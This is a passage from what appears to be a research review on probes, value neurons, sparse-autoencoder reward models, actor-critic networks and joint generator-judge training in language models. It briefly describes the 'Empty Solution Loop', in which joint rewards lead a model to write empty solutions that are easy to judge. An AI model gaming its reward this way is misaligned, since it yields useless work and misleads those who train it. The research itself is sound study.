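The probe's best accuracy on MATH was 79%. About 77% of the intermediate answers in that dataset were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have been nearly as accurate. The AUC is better evidence, because a constant prediction would score 0.5.

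Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. Among answers to which a well-calibrated probe gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted predictions into bins and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × | share that are right − average prediction |

The error was 0.03 for the Llama model on MATH. The paper describes the errors as generally below 0.1, but 6 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset had errors of 0.10 to 0.14. Four of those six came from AIME, a harder competition, with at most 30 test problems. The error on AIME rose to between 0.25 and 0.31 with probes from other datasets.

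The probe could also make predictions before the model had stated its answer. Its accuracy was 14 points below its peak a tenth of the way through a piece, 10 points below at the halfway mark and 5 points below near the end. This trend fits a value signal, since value should become easier to estimate as the answer approaches. However, the early predictions were less accurate than always predicting "right".

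In a practical test, the researchers stopped the Llama model as soon as the probe's output for an intermediate answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly less accurate, reaching about 82.5% with the same token budget at which stopping with the probe reached 87.4%.

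Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models represent correctness but fail to use that information efficiently. The model may have kept going for a simpler reason. It learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, which include a lot of rechecking, so it may recheck out of habit, whatever its internal evaluation. *The Value Axis* (2026) offers some evidence that models do use such a signal. It describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that predicts whether the model believes its answer to a competition problem is right, and that also affects how often it backtracks.

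The probe may also rely on question difficulty, which alone could give it a good AUC and let it beat a fixed stopping point. The text also contains clues, since an answer the model has reached three times is more likely to be right. Comparing answers to the same question after similar amounts of reasoning would rule out both explanations. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) concerns a related problem. Its high-reward solutions were typically longer than the low-reward ones, so a feature that separates the two groups might only indicate whether a solution is finished.

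### A value estimate from 1% of the coordinates

Xu and colleagues wanted to know how value information is arranged within the residual stream. They call each coordinate of the stream a neuron, though the word usually refers to a unit inside an MLP block. In Qwen2.5-7B the stream has 3,584 coordinates, so 1% is about 36. Most of their experiments use 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They proceeded as follows:

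1. The model solved problems, and the researchers recorded the hidden states at one layer and whether each final answer was right.
2. They trained a small two-layer network, the value probe, to minimise the sum of squared TD errors. This pulls each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual reward.
3. They ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights that connect each one to the probe's first layer.
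4. They removed the lowest-ranked coordinates from the probe's input and measured how well it still predicted success from the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

The AUC hardly changed even when only 1% of the coordinates were left. The same was true for coding and instruction-following tasks, and in Llama and Phi models. The researchers call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

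This shows that a few coordinates are enough to make the prediction, but many other parts of the stream may carry the same information. Training probes on the other 99% of coordinates, or on random sets of 36, would test that. Xu and colleagues argue that a few coordinates can hold value because it is a single number, but a single number can equally be encoded along a direction that involves every coordinate.

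At the end of the question, where only difficulty can matter, the value probe predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67 across four small models and two benchmarks. Question length alone had an AUC of 0.62, and in the smallest model it predicted success better than the probe on both benchmarks. The comparison slightly favours the probe because the researchers used the best pruning level for each result. At the end of a full solution, where the state can also reflect the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

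The value coordinates seem to exist before reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the search in the original Qwen2.5-7B and in two models that different teams had trained from it. The top 1% of coordinates in the original had an IoU of 0.28 with those in one trained model and 0.29 with those in the other, or about 16 shared coordinates out of 36. The IoU for random sets was 0.005. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. Its vectors for reward and punishment come from models trained on mazes, but they have the same effects in models without maze training.

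### The "dopamine" signal

Xu and colleagues then looked for TD errors. At the end of each paragraph of a solution, they had the model complete the solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the value. They trained a second probe to predict the change in value over a paragraph from the average hidden state in that paragraph, keeping only paragraphs in which the value changed by more than 0.3. Again, a small share of the hidden-state coordinates predicted the change about as well as all of them did, and the researchers named these coordinates dopamine neurons.

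The signal is weak. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual TD errors averaged 0.28 across layers, at the best of the four cut-offs tested. Plots of one coordinate, number 1517 in layer 5, show a peak when the model finds a key step and a dip when it makes a mistake, but they cover only a few selected solutions.

A search experiment gives better evidence that the probe is useful. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates for the next step, and a scoring method picked one. The table shows the average accuracy of three models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

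| How the next step was picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 66.1% |
| Highest average log-probability of its tokens | 64.2% |
| Model's own estimate that the candidate is correct | 67.3% |
| Dopamine probe | 72.3% |

In these models, the most probable step was no better than a random pick, although for the ideal agent log-probability measures advantage, so the most probable step should tend to be the best one. Averaging over tokens instead of summing complicates the comparison slightly. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the signal that generates text also evaluates it. The dopamine probe beat the model's own judgement by five points, but the probe had been trained on the outcomes of many repeated attempts and the model had not. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on easier problems, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics to 94.4%, compared with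 90.7% for random picks.

### Switching the value coordinates off

To test whether the 7-billion-parameter model depends on the value coordinates, the researchers set the top 1% to zero, one layer at a time. The intact model's accuracy on MATH500 is 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed random coordinates and coordinates selected in the same way with a next-token probe. They also compared against Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations.

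| Layer | Value | Random | Next token | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Switching off the value coordinates in layer 2 barely changed factual recall. Accuracy went from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But it dropped from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the coordinates may be specifically related to reward.

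Answer length could explain the difference between reasoning and recall. If the ablation added a 0.24% risk at every token of an error that makes the answer wrong, a 300-token solution would avoid such errors with a probability of 0.9976³⁰⁰, or 0.49, which roughly matches the MATH500 result for layer 2. A five-token factual answer would avoid them 99% of the time. Damage unrelated to value could therefore affect long solutions much more than short answers. A test on long texts that need no reasoning, such as copying a page, would separate the two explanations. The researchers tested recall only in layer 2, not in layer 5, where the ablation left almost no mathematical ability.

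### Why such separate coordinates matter so much

The value coordinates overlap with the next-token coordinates by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. With about 36 coordinates in each set, both figures mean less than one shared coordinate per layer. This seems strange because writing a solution consists entirely of producing next tokens, yet the model needs the coordinates that predict success and doesn't need the nearly disjoint set that best predicts the next token.

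Removing the coordinates that the next-token probe selects did no harm, so the model clearly doesn't need them to generate text. In layers 2 to 5 of a 28-layer network, the model has yet to do most of the computation that determines the next token. The probe selects whichever coordinates help it guess the token early, and later layers may not use those coordinates at all. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether generating and evaluating are separate.

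Removing the value coordinates damages the model, possibly because it uses value to choose its next step. If so, a model without them should make particular kinds of mistake, such as persisting with a hopeless approach or accepting a bad result. A description of the failed solutions would help test this, since a model that has lost only its value signal should still write fluent mathematics, whereas a generally damaged one may write nonsense.

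The other possibility is that these coordinates are important for reasons unrelated to value. Some coordinates of the residual stream have unusually large activity. Before each block, the network divides the whole stream by its overall size:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ / √(average of all x²)

Suppose 3,583 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 300. The divisor is then about 5.1. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the divisor to 1, so every other coordinate reaches the next block about five times as strong as usual. Large coordinates may also dominate what a probe learns, so the search for value neurons could pick them out just because they are large. Related models would also tend to have the same large coordinates, which could explain part of the overlap between the original Qwen model and its trained versions.

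Xu and colleagues tested several known kinds of unusual coordinate and weight in layer 2. Removing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between states, lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points. Removing the largest activations did not lower it. Removing the value coordinates lowered it by 38.2 points, so size alone probably doesn't explain the damage in that layer. But they did not run these controls in layers 3 to 5, where the losses were even greater, and they still list large activity as an unresolved confound. They also don't know how stable the selection of value coordinates is, because training the probe on different solutions might lead to other coordinates being selected. They describe the interventions as preliminary, although they write in their conclusion that the experiments "confirm" a specific link to reward. They thank Nell Watson for an independent,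 pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

A better ablation would replace each coordinate with its value from another problem. Zeroing a coordinate may do harm only because it removes a constant that the network relies on, as it did in Yavuz's experiment with questions about capitals.

The researchers should also check that the ablation removed the value information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that a new probe can often find the same information elsewhere after the original probe's direction is deleted. It recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before drawing any conclusion about necessity. If a new value probe still predicted success after the ablation, the loss of value information could not explain the drop in accuracy.

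The experiment also tests only how well the model generates solutions. Nobody has reported whether removing the value coordinates makes a model worse at judging solutions that someone else supplies. If the model could still judge them as well as before, "value neurons" would be a poor name for those coordinates.

### Reward models built from language models

A reward model is a language model that training has turned into a dedicated judge. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace its unembedding with an output of a single number r, and train it on pairs of answers of which people preferred one:

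loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Before this training, the judge's layers are identical to those of a network that generates text. Features that matter to the reward might therefore come from the original model or arise during training. Three studies have used sparse autoencoders to examine these features, in networks that differ from the original model to varying degrees.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, scored answers using the activations of unmodified language models. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on preferred and rejected answers, and used existing feature dictionaries to see which features were active at the last token. They kept the 128 features most typical of preferred answers and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. A small network then computed a score from the projections of the model's internal state onto these 256 directions. This method needed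 less than 1% of the trainable parameters of ordinary reward models. With 1,000 labelled examples and Gemma 2 9B, it judged truthfulness more accurately than all the other reward models they compared, and safety more accurately than most of them. The activations of an ordinary language model therefore contain much of the information needed to judge answers. The experiment covers only finished answers, so it does not show whether the model uses these features when it writes.

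Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a feature dictionary on the middle layer of Llama 3 models while they read ordinary web text. They then discarded the layers above it and computed the reward directly from the feature strengths z:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

In this design, called SARM, preference training adjusts the weights w and the layers below the dictionary, while the dictionary itself stays fixed. GPT-4o described each feature from the texts that activated it. These are four of the examples:

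| Feature | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive language | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

These features describe an answer's topic and tone. A wrong calculation would presumably activate the first feature as much as a right one, so they are a different kind of evaluation from the value and correctness signals. The "ethical" feature was also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which suggests that it partly tracks politeness.

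Features learned from the language model helped with judging. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but 68.4 when the dictionary's encoder started from random weights. The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety feature, which raised the rewards of safe answers and hardly changed the others. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, changing a feature's weight necessarily changes the reward wherever that feature is active.

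Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, worked in the opposite order. They first trained reward models from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers that differ in safety, then trained the dictionary on the reward model's own activations. For each feature, they compared its total activity on preferred answers (h⁺) and on rejected ones (h⁻):

score = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

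The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety and gave 32 of them the highest rating. The top-ranked feature scored 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. By the formula, a positive score means the feature is more active on the *preferred* answers, so this feature may respond to any discussion of harmful topics, including refusals.

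Shi and colleagues used the features to find the training pairs that contributed most to teaching safety. New reward models trained with the labels reversed on a small number of these pairs did much worse on safety, but their scores on general chat hardly changed. This shows that the features can be used to find influential data. It is less direct evidence about how the reward model computes its score, because the researchers changed the data and not the features.

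None of these three studies was designed to compare a reward model's features with those of the model it came from. The comparison would be easiest with SARM, because its dictionary comes from the original language model. Running both models on the same answers would show whether the "calculations and programming" feature still activates on the same texts after preference training. It might not, because the layers that feed the dictionary have changed.

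Other work comes closer to comparing language models with reward models. *SteerRM* (2026), which aims to remove biases from reward models, measures how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of a base Llama model and a reward model. If one autoencoder works for both, the two networks probably use similar directions, but the features that determine the reward could still matter little for generating text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models and found that their preferences on several dimensions of human values depend on the language model they started from. A reward model therefore keeps some of its base model's value biases, although this evidence comes from its scores and not from individual features.

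A suitable tool already exists. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from one set of feature strengths f:

h(original) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

h(tuned) ≈ f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

Each feature has one direction, d, in the original model and another, d′, in the tuned one. If d is close to zero and d′ is not, the feature is probably new. That study compares language models before and after tuning, but the same method would work on a language model and the reward model built from it. Researchers could then find the inherited features that most affect the reward, switch them off in the original model, and see whether its writing gets worse.

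## What training does when one network has both jobs

A trained reward model can judge text but can no longer write it. Other training methods keep both abilities in one network and adjust the same parameters for each. Training the network to judge might then strengthen features that also help it write, or it might overwrite them. The same problem comes up in simpler networks that learn to play video games.

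### Actors and critics

An actor-critic network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return, the total reward still to come. In the shared design, one stack of layers turns the input into a vector. One small output layer uses that vector to choose an action, and another uses it to predict the return. In the separate design, the actor and the critic each have their own stack.

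Earlier work had found that separate stacks of layers learn faster than shared ones and do better on new levels of a game. One explanation was that the two training signals interfere with each other in shared layers. Another, proposed by Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the two jobs need different information, so the best representation for one is generally not the best for the other.

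Their definition of the best representation has two conditions. Let φ be the representation, ω the parameters of the output layer that reads it, and ℓ the training loss. An optimal representation φ* satisfies

min over ω of ℓ(ω, φ*) = min over ω and φ of ℓ(ω, φ)

An output layer that receives only φ* can do the job as well as any network of this kind. Among the representations that allow this, φ* must also have the fewest distinct states, so it keeps only what the job requires.

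Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a reward for every right decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 point and the line holds three parts:

| Part being inspected | State the actor needs | State the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| First, good | accept | 3 points to come |
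| Second, defective | reject | 2 points to come |
| Third, good | accept | 1 point to come |

The actor needs only two states, because the number of parts left never changes the right action. The critic needs a state for each possible return. An ideal agent always decides correctly, so the return depends only on how many parts are left, and the critic doesn't need to represent whether the current part is defective. An actor given only the critic's states could not tell good parts from defective ones, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

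Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared network generally can't have a representation that is optimal for both the actor and the critic, but this follows from the second condition. A representation with six states, one for each combination in the example, would let both work perfectly, although it would be larger than either needs. The argument therefore matters most for networks with little spare capacity, and much less for a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

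Extra information can still do harm by encouraging the actor to memorise its training levels. The return reveals something about which level the agent is playing, since only some levels have many parts. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the agent can do on levels in general than on its training levels:

return on training levels − return on all levels ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z;L) / |L| )

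Here |L| is the number of training levels, D is the range of possible returns, and I(Z;L) is the mutual information between the actor's representation and the level, or how much the representation reveals about which level it is. The guarantee is tighter for an actor that carries less information about the level, but an actor that carries more won't necessarily do worse.

They then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that tests performance on new levels. The table shows how the information in each separate representation differed from that in a shared one for PPO, a standard algorithm.

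| What the representation reveals | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The two representations specialised much as the theory predicts. Separate networks were also more efficient and outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

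In the second row, the separate actor carried 37% more information about the return than the shared representation did, although it wasn't trained to predict the return. This seems to be because the critic's predictions are used to update the actor, which steers the agent towards situations where the screen contains more information about the return. The actor's representation kept about the same share of the available information as before, but more was available, so giving the actor and critic separate parameters doesn't guarantee that the content of their representations is independent.

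Separation is not always best. Two of the algorithms Garcin and colleagues tested train the actor's representation to predict the return, and they perform well when they do this on large, varied batches of experience. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor benefits from information that holds across levels, whatever it is about. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against giving the actor details of particular levels than against having it share a representation with the evaluator. The networks also had at most a few million parameters and learned from screen images, whereas a language model starts with features from pre-training that already serve many tasks.

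### Whether practice at one job helps the other

A simple calculation shows what to look for in language models. Let G be the training loss for generating and J the loss for judging. A small training step on judging moves the parameters by −η∇J, where η is the step size. The loss for generating then changes by about

ΔG ≈ −η · (∇G · ∇J)

Training the network to evaluate improves its generating if the gradients for the two jobs point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposing directions. If the jobs depend on entirely separate parameters, the dot product of the gradients is zero and generating doesn't change. A change in either direction is therefore a sign that the jobs share parameters, but those parameters may have nothing to do with quality. They might only handle reading the question or choosing the format of the reply.

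Researchers have found both harms and benefits. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave two models a passage and a question about it, then had each model judge its own answer. The passage was the only source of information, which reduces the role of stored facts. The models were more accurate at generating than at judging on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps.

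This pattern could come from how the scores are calculated. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer is right 80% of the time. A judge with 70% accuracy would look worse than the generator on that benchmark and better on a harder one where only 40% of the answers are right, even if judging is equally difficult on both. If Bandyopadhyay's scores are plain accuracy over all of a model's answers, the three benchmarks show that the verdicts were less accurate than approving every answer, but not that judging needs more ability than generating. An AUC for the verdicts would be more informative.

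Bandyopadhyay attributes the poor verdicts to what the models attended to. They attended to the passage 3 to 5 times less when judging than when generating, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging. This fits the idea that the two jobs use the network differently, but low attention doesn't prove that the passage has no effect on the verdict, because earlier positions may already have collected the relevant information. In the Google DeepMind trivia experiments, for example, the position that produced the rating drew on an evaluation stored at the line break after the answer. Blocking attention to the passage from different positions would show how the information reaches the verdict.

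The training results are more direct evidence about sharing. Bandyopadhyay fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training on generating made the models accept too many answers when judging, and training on judging made them worse at generating. The calculation above then implies that the two jobs share some parameters. But training a model to give short verdicts may make it worse at anything else. Training it on an unrelated yes-or-no task of the same length would show how much of the harm is specific to judging.

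Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found nearly the opposite in mathematics. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps, rewarding one copy for solving problems correctly and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right.

Both copies learned by a method called GRPO, which samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards:

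advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight outputs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the table, the solving scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the judging scores are for solutions written by a different model.

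| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much less. The largest judge-trained model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the copy trained to solve.

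Training to solve did not improve judging in the two smaller models tested by Chen and colleagues, who conclude that the benefit runs only from judging to solving. In the largest model, however, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The one-way benefit may therefore be limited to small models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

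Training a model to judge answers may improve its solving because a model that can reason at length before its verdict can check an answer by working through the problem again. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also strengthen the reasoning that solves problems, so practice at judging would partly be practice at generating. If solving still improved when the model had to give its verdict immediately, that would be better evidence for a shared representation of correctness. Another useful control would reward verdicts that match random labels, since some of the gain might come from training on mathematical text of any kind.

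Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training, either teaching the model to judge before teaching it to solve or alternating between the two. They report that both methods outperformed training on solving alone.

Even when both jobs use exactly the same signal, a network can be good at one and useless at the other. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies judges whose score for an answer comes directly from the probability of writing it:

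score(y) = β · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here π(y) is the model's probability of writing the answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and β is a constant. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. After training, Pythia-1B could accurately tell correct routes from incorrect ones, but it could not write any correct routes.

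Suppose a correct route and an incorrect one each start with a probability of one in a trillion, and training doubles the correct route's probability and halves the other's. Their scores now differ by β · log 4, which is enough to separate them reliably, but the model will still almost never write the correct route, because its probability is only two in a trillion. So a gap between judging and generating, such as the one Davidson and colleagues found for newly taught facts, doesn't imply that the model uses separate features for the two tasks.

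### One model in both roles

Several training systems now use the model as its own judge. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes methods that improve a generator and a verifier together. One of them, S2R, trains a generator to check its own work, with feedback on individual steps and on the final result. One practical reason to train both, according to the survey, is that a verifier trained only on one fixed generator's poor answers may learn patterns that fail on better ones.

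In *V₁* (2026), the model writes several solutions to each problem and trains on them both to generate and to evaluate. It receives a reward of 1 for a solution that passes all the tests, and a separate reward when its scores for a pair of solutions match their correctness. This model outperformed one trained only to generate, even when both chose among their solutions by judging them in pairs.

Joint rewards can also teach the model to write empty solutions. This may happen if the model is trained to judge pairs in which both solutions are wrong, because empty solutions are easy to mark as wrong, which makes the judging reward high. *V₁* calls this the Empty Solution Loop. It links the two jobs through the text the model writes, so it could happen even if they shared no internal features.

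The clearest argument for sharing comes from Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*. Their system, SCORE, trains one set of weights to write long research reports and to evaluate them. They reason that both jobs require the model to understand the question, weigh the evidence and follow an argument, so improving the evaluator should also improve the representations that the writer uses. Each round of training works like this:

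1. In the evaluator's role, the model chooses criteria for a question, such as factual support or coverage, and gives each one a weight.
2. In the writer's role, it searches for evidence and writes eight reports.
3. As evaluator again, it scores the reports, and GRPO makes the better ones more probable.
4. The evaluator earns a reward if the eight reports reach similar conclusions, measured by the words they share.

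SCORE improved reports in all four combinations of two models and two research agents, by 2.5 to 5.0 points on a 100-point scale. An ordinary method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs came within 0.6 points of SCORE in three of the four. SCORE's advantage was clearest in citations. With Qwen2.5-7B in one agent, SCORE raised the share of valid citations from 36% to 66%, while the ordinary method lowered it to 31%.

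Zhu and colleagues say that their ablations examine the choice to share weights, but the ablations they describe remove or freeze parts of the system. None gives the writer and the evaluator separate weights, which is the comparison needed to support the claim. Zhu and colleagues also show that models which write better reports tend to be better evaluators, but general ability could produce this correlation without any shared machinery for the two jobs.

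The evaluator's reward makes the result harder to interpret. The evaluator is rewarded for choosing criteria that lead to consistent reports, not for judging accurately, so the model isn't trained to judge in the usual sense. When the researchers froze the writer, the share of valid citations dropped sharply. They think the evaluator had learned to choose superficial criteria that produce uniform text. GPT-5.2, an outside model, also adjusts the permitted criteria every five steps. The improvement may therefore come more from varied and well-chosen criteria than from shared representations.

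Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, made some of the comparisons that SCORE lacks, although their model judges edited images. It has one shared stack of layers with two outputs. One gives an image a score, and the other writes a critique of it. Training combines the two losses:

loss = 0.3 · (loss for ranking images) + 0.7 · (loss for writing critiques)

GPT-5 supplied critiques for 200,000 examples. The researchers varied the text the model learned to write but kept the images and human preferences the same. After training, the model can give its score without writing anything. The table shows how often its scores agreed with human judgements on EditReward-Bench, a test of image-editing judges.

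| Text the model learned to write | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Neutral descriptions of the images | 82.3% |
| Critiques that belong to other images | 68.3% |
| Critiques written without knowing the human score | 84.0% |
| Critiques written to fit the human score | 85.1% |

Learning to describe the images improved the scores, and learning to write evaluations of them helped more. The mismatched critiques rule out the idea that any fluent text would have worked. Neutral descriptions produced about half of the gain, so part of it reflects better perception rather than better evaluation.

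The joint training also changed the internal representation. Yang and colleagues measured its effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations really use. It is calculated from the singular values s₁, s₂, …, which measure how strongly the activations extend along each direction:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ), with pᵢ = sᵢ / Σ s

Effective rank is 10 when ten directions are equally strong and near 1 when one direction dominates. It was 46.9 without writing and 91.8 with critiques. The reported value for neutral descriptions is 78.7, but the entropy listed beside it implies about 60, which makes that comparison uncertain. Effective rank counts directions but doesn't show which carry information about quality.

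This model also never produces the images it judges. Its two outputs, a number and a text, both express an evaluation. The experiment is good evidence that these outputs can share features, but it doesn't show much about whether a network judges an answer with the same features it would use to produce it.

None of these studies follows an internal quality feature through joint training. They measure how well the finished models write and judge, and Yang and colleagues add only a summary of the whole representation. A suitable experiment would save copies of the model at regular intervals, find the features that affect its verdicts in each copy, and test by ablation whether those features increasingly affect its answers too. It would also need two separate models, one trained for each job, to show which changes come from combining the jobs.

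### When training changes only the readout

Training can greatly change a model's verdicts without much changing the information behind them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper article or summary of a textbook chapter.

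Commercial models are bad at identifying AI-written chat messages, even when they wrote the messages themselves. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the chat messages and then judged them. With any of five prompts, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 14%.

For the open models, Laubrock compared the probability of the answer "AI" with that of "human", and measured how well this preference separated the two kinds of text:

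d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

As before, z converts a share into standard deviations. A negative d′ means the network leans more strongly toward "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A badly placed threshold explained much of the gap between probes and answers in the work of Villuri and colleagues, but it can't produce a negative d′ because it doesn't change the order of the texts.

Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The d′ values for the models' answers were mostly near zero, and many were negative. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ on the same prompt by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), which is about the same as a drop in AUC from 0.50 to 0.41. The average d′ fell in all six model families, but it rose in 4 of the 18 individual comparisons.

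The probes are weaker evidence of a hidden judgement than they appear, because a classifier that only counted words did at least as well. A probe could therefore succeed on any network that represents the wording. A probe trained on newspaper articles also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The models evidently represent clues to authorship, but they seem to have no single direction for "written by an AI" that works on all kinds of text.

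To locate the effect of post-training, Laubrock built hybrids with the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another. This technique, called model stitching, works here because both versions started from the same weights. For the 32-layer model Apertus 1.5 8B, the results on the textbook summaries were:

| Lower 8 layers | Upper 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
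| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The lower layers determined whether the hybrid could do the task, so fine-tuning had changed more than the last step before the answer. However, the last hybrid did much worse than either original. Laubrock acknowledges that some of this failure may come from combining layers that no longer fit together.

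In activation patching between the two versions at layer 16, swapping the states at the text tokens had no effect in either Apertus or OLMo 2, while swapping the states at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. By the middle of the network, then, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, the states at the text tokens carried part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

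A second task showed the opposite effect. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on the base models had the highest d′ this test can measure, 4.54, in every case. The answers varied:

| Model | Answers of the base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
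| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training corrected the judgement in the four models that had it wrong. The two Gemma base models rarely gave either permitted answer, so their starting values are uncertain. The information that the corrected models needed was already available before post-training.

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents a negated statement, not just the readout. Copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%.

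The difference between the two tasks may come from the training data. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a text was written by an AI. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, about 2,000 judgements of whether German news articles were written by an AI. The table shows the d′ of the answers.

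| Texts to judge | No judgements added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on two thousand correct labels took the model from useless to excellent at judging news, but made it worse than chance at judging chat messages. Probes on the text's tokens worked almost equally well before and after this training. It did change the model's representations at the position where the model forms its answer. Training on random labels also changed the representations there but did not improve the verdicts, so the improvement depended on the content of the labels.

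Laubrock then tested what the new readout used. A probe trained on news in the base model ranked the chat messages similarly to the fine-tuned model, with a correlation of 0.68. For the model trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. Classifiers based only on the wording correlated less with the fine-tuned model, at 0.32 and 0.43. The training therefore seems to have connected the verdict to features the network already had, and the model kept relying on them even where they were misleading.

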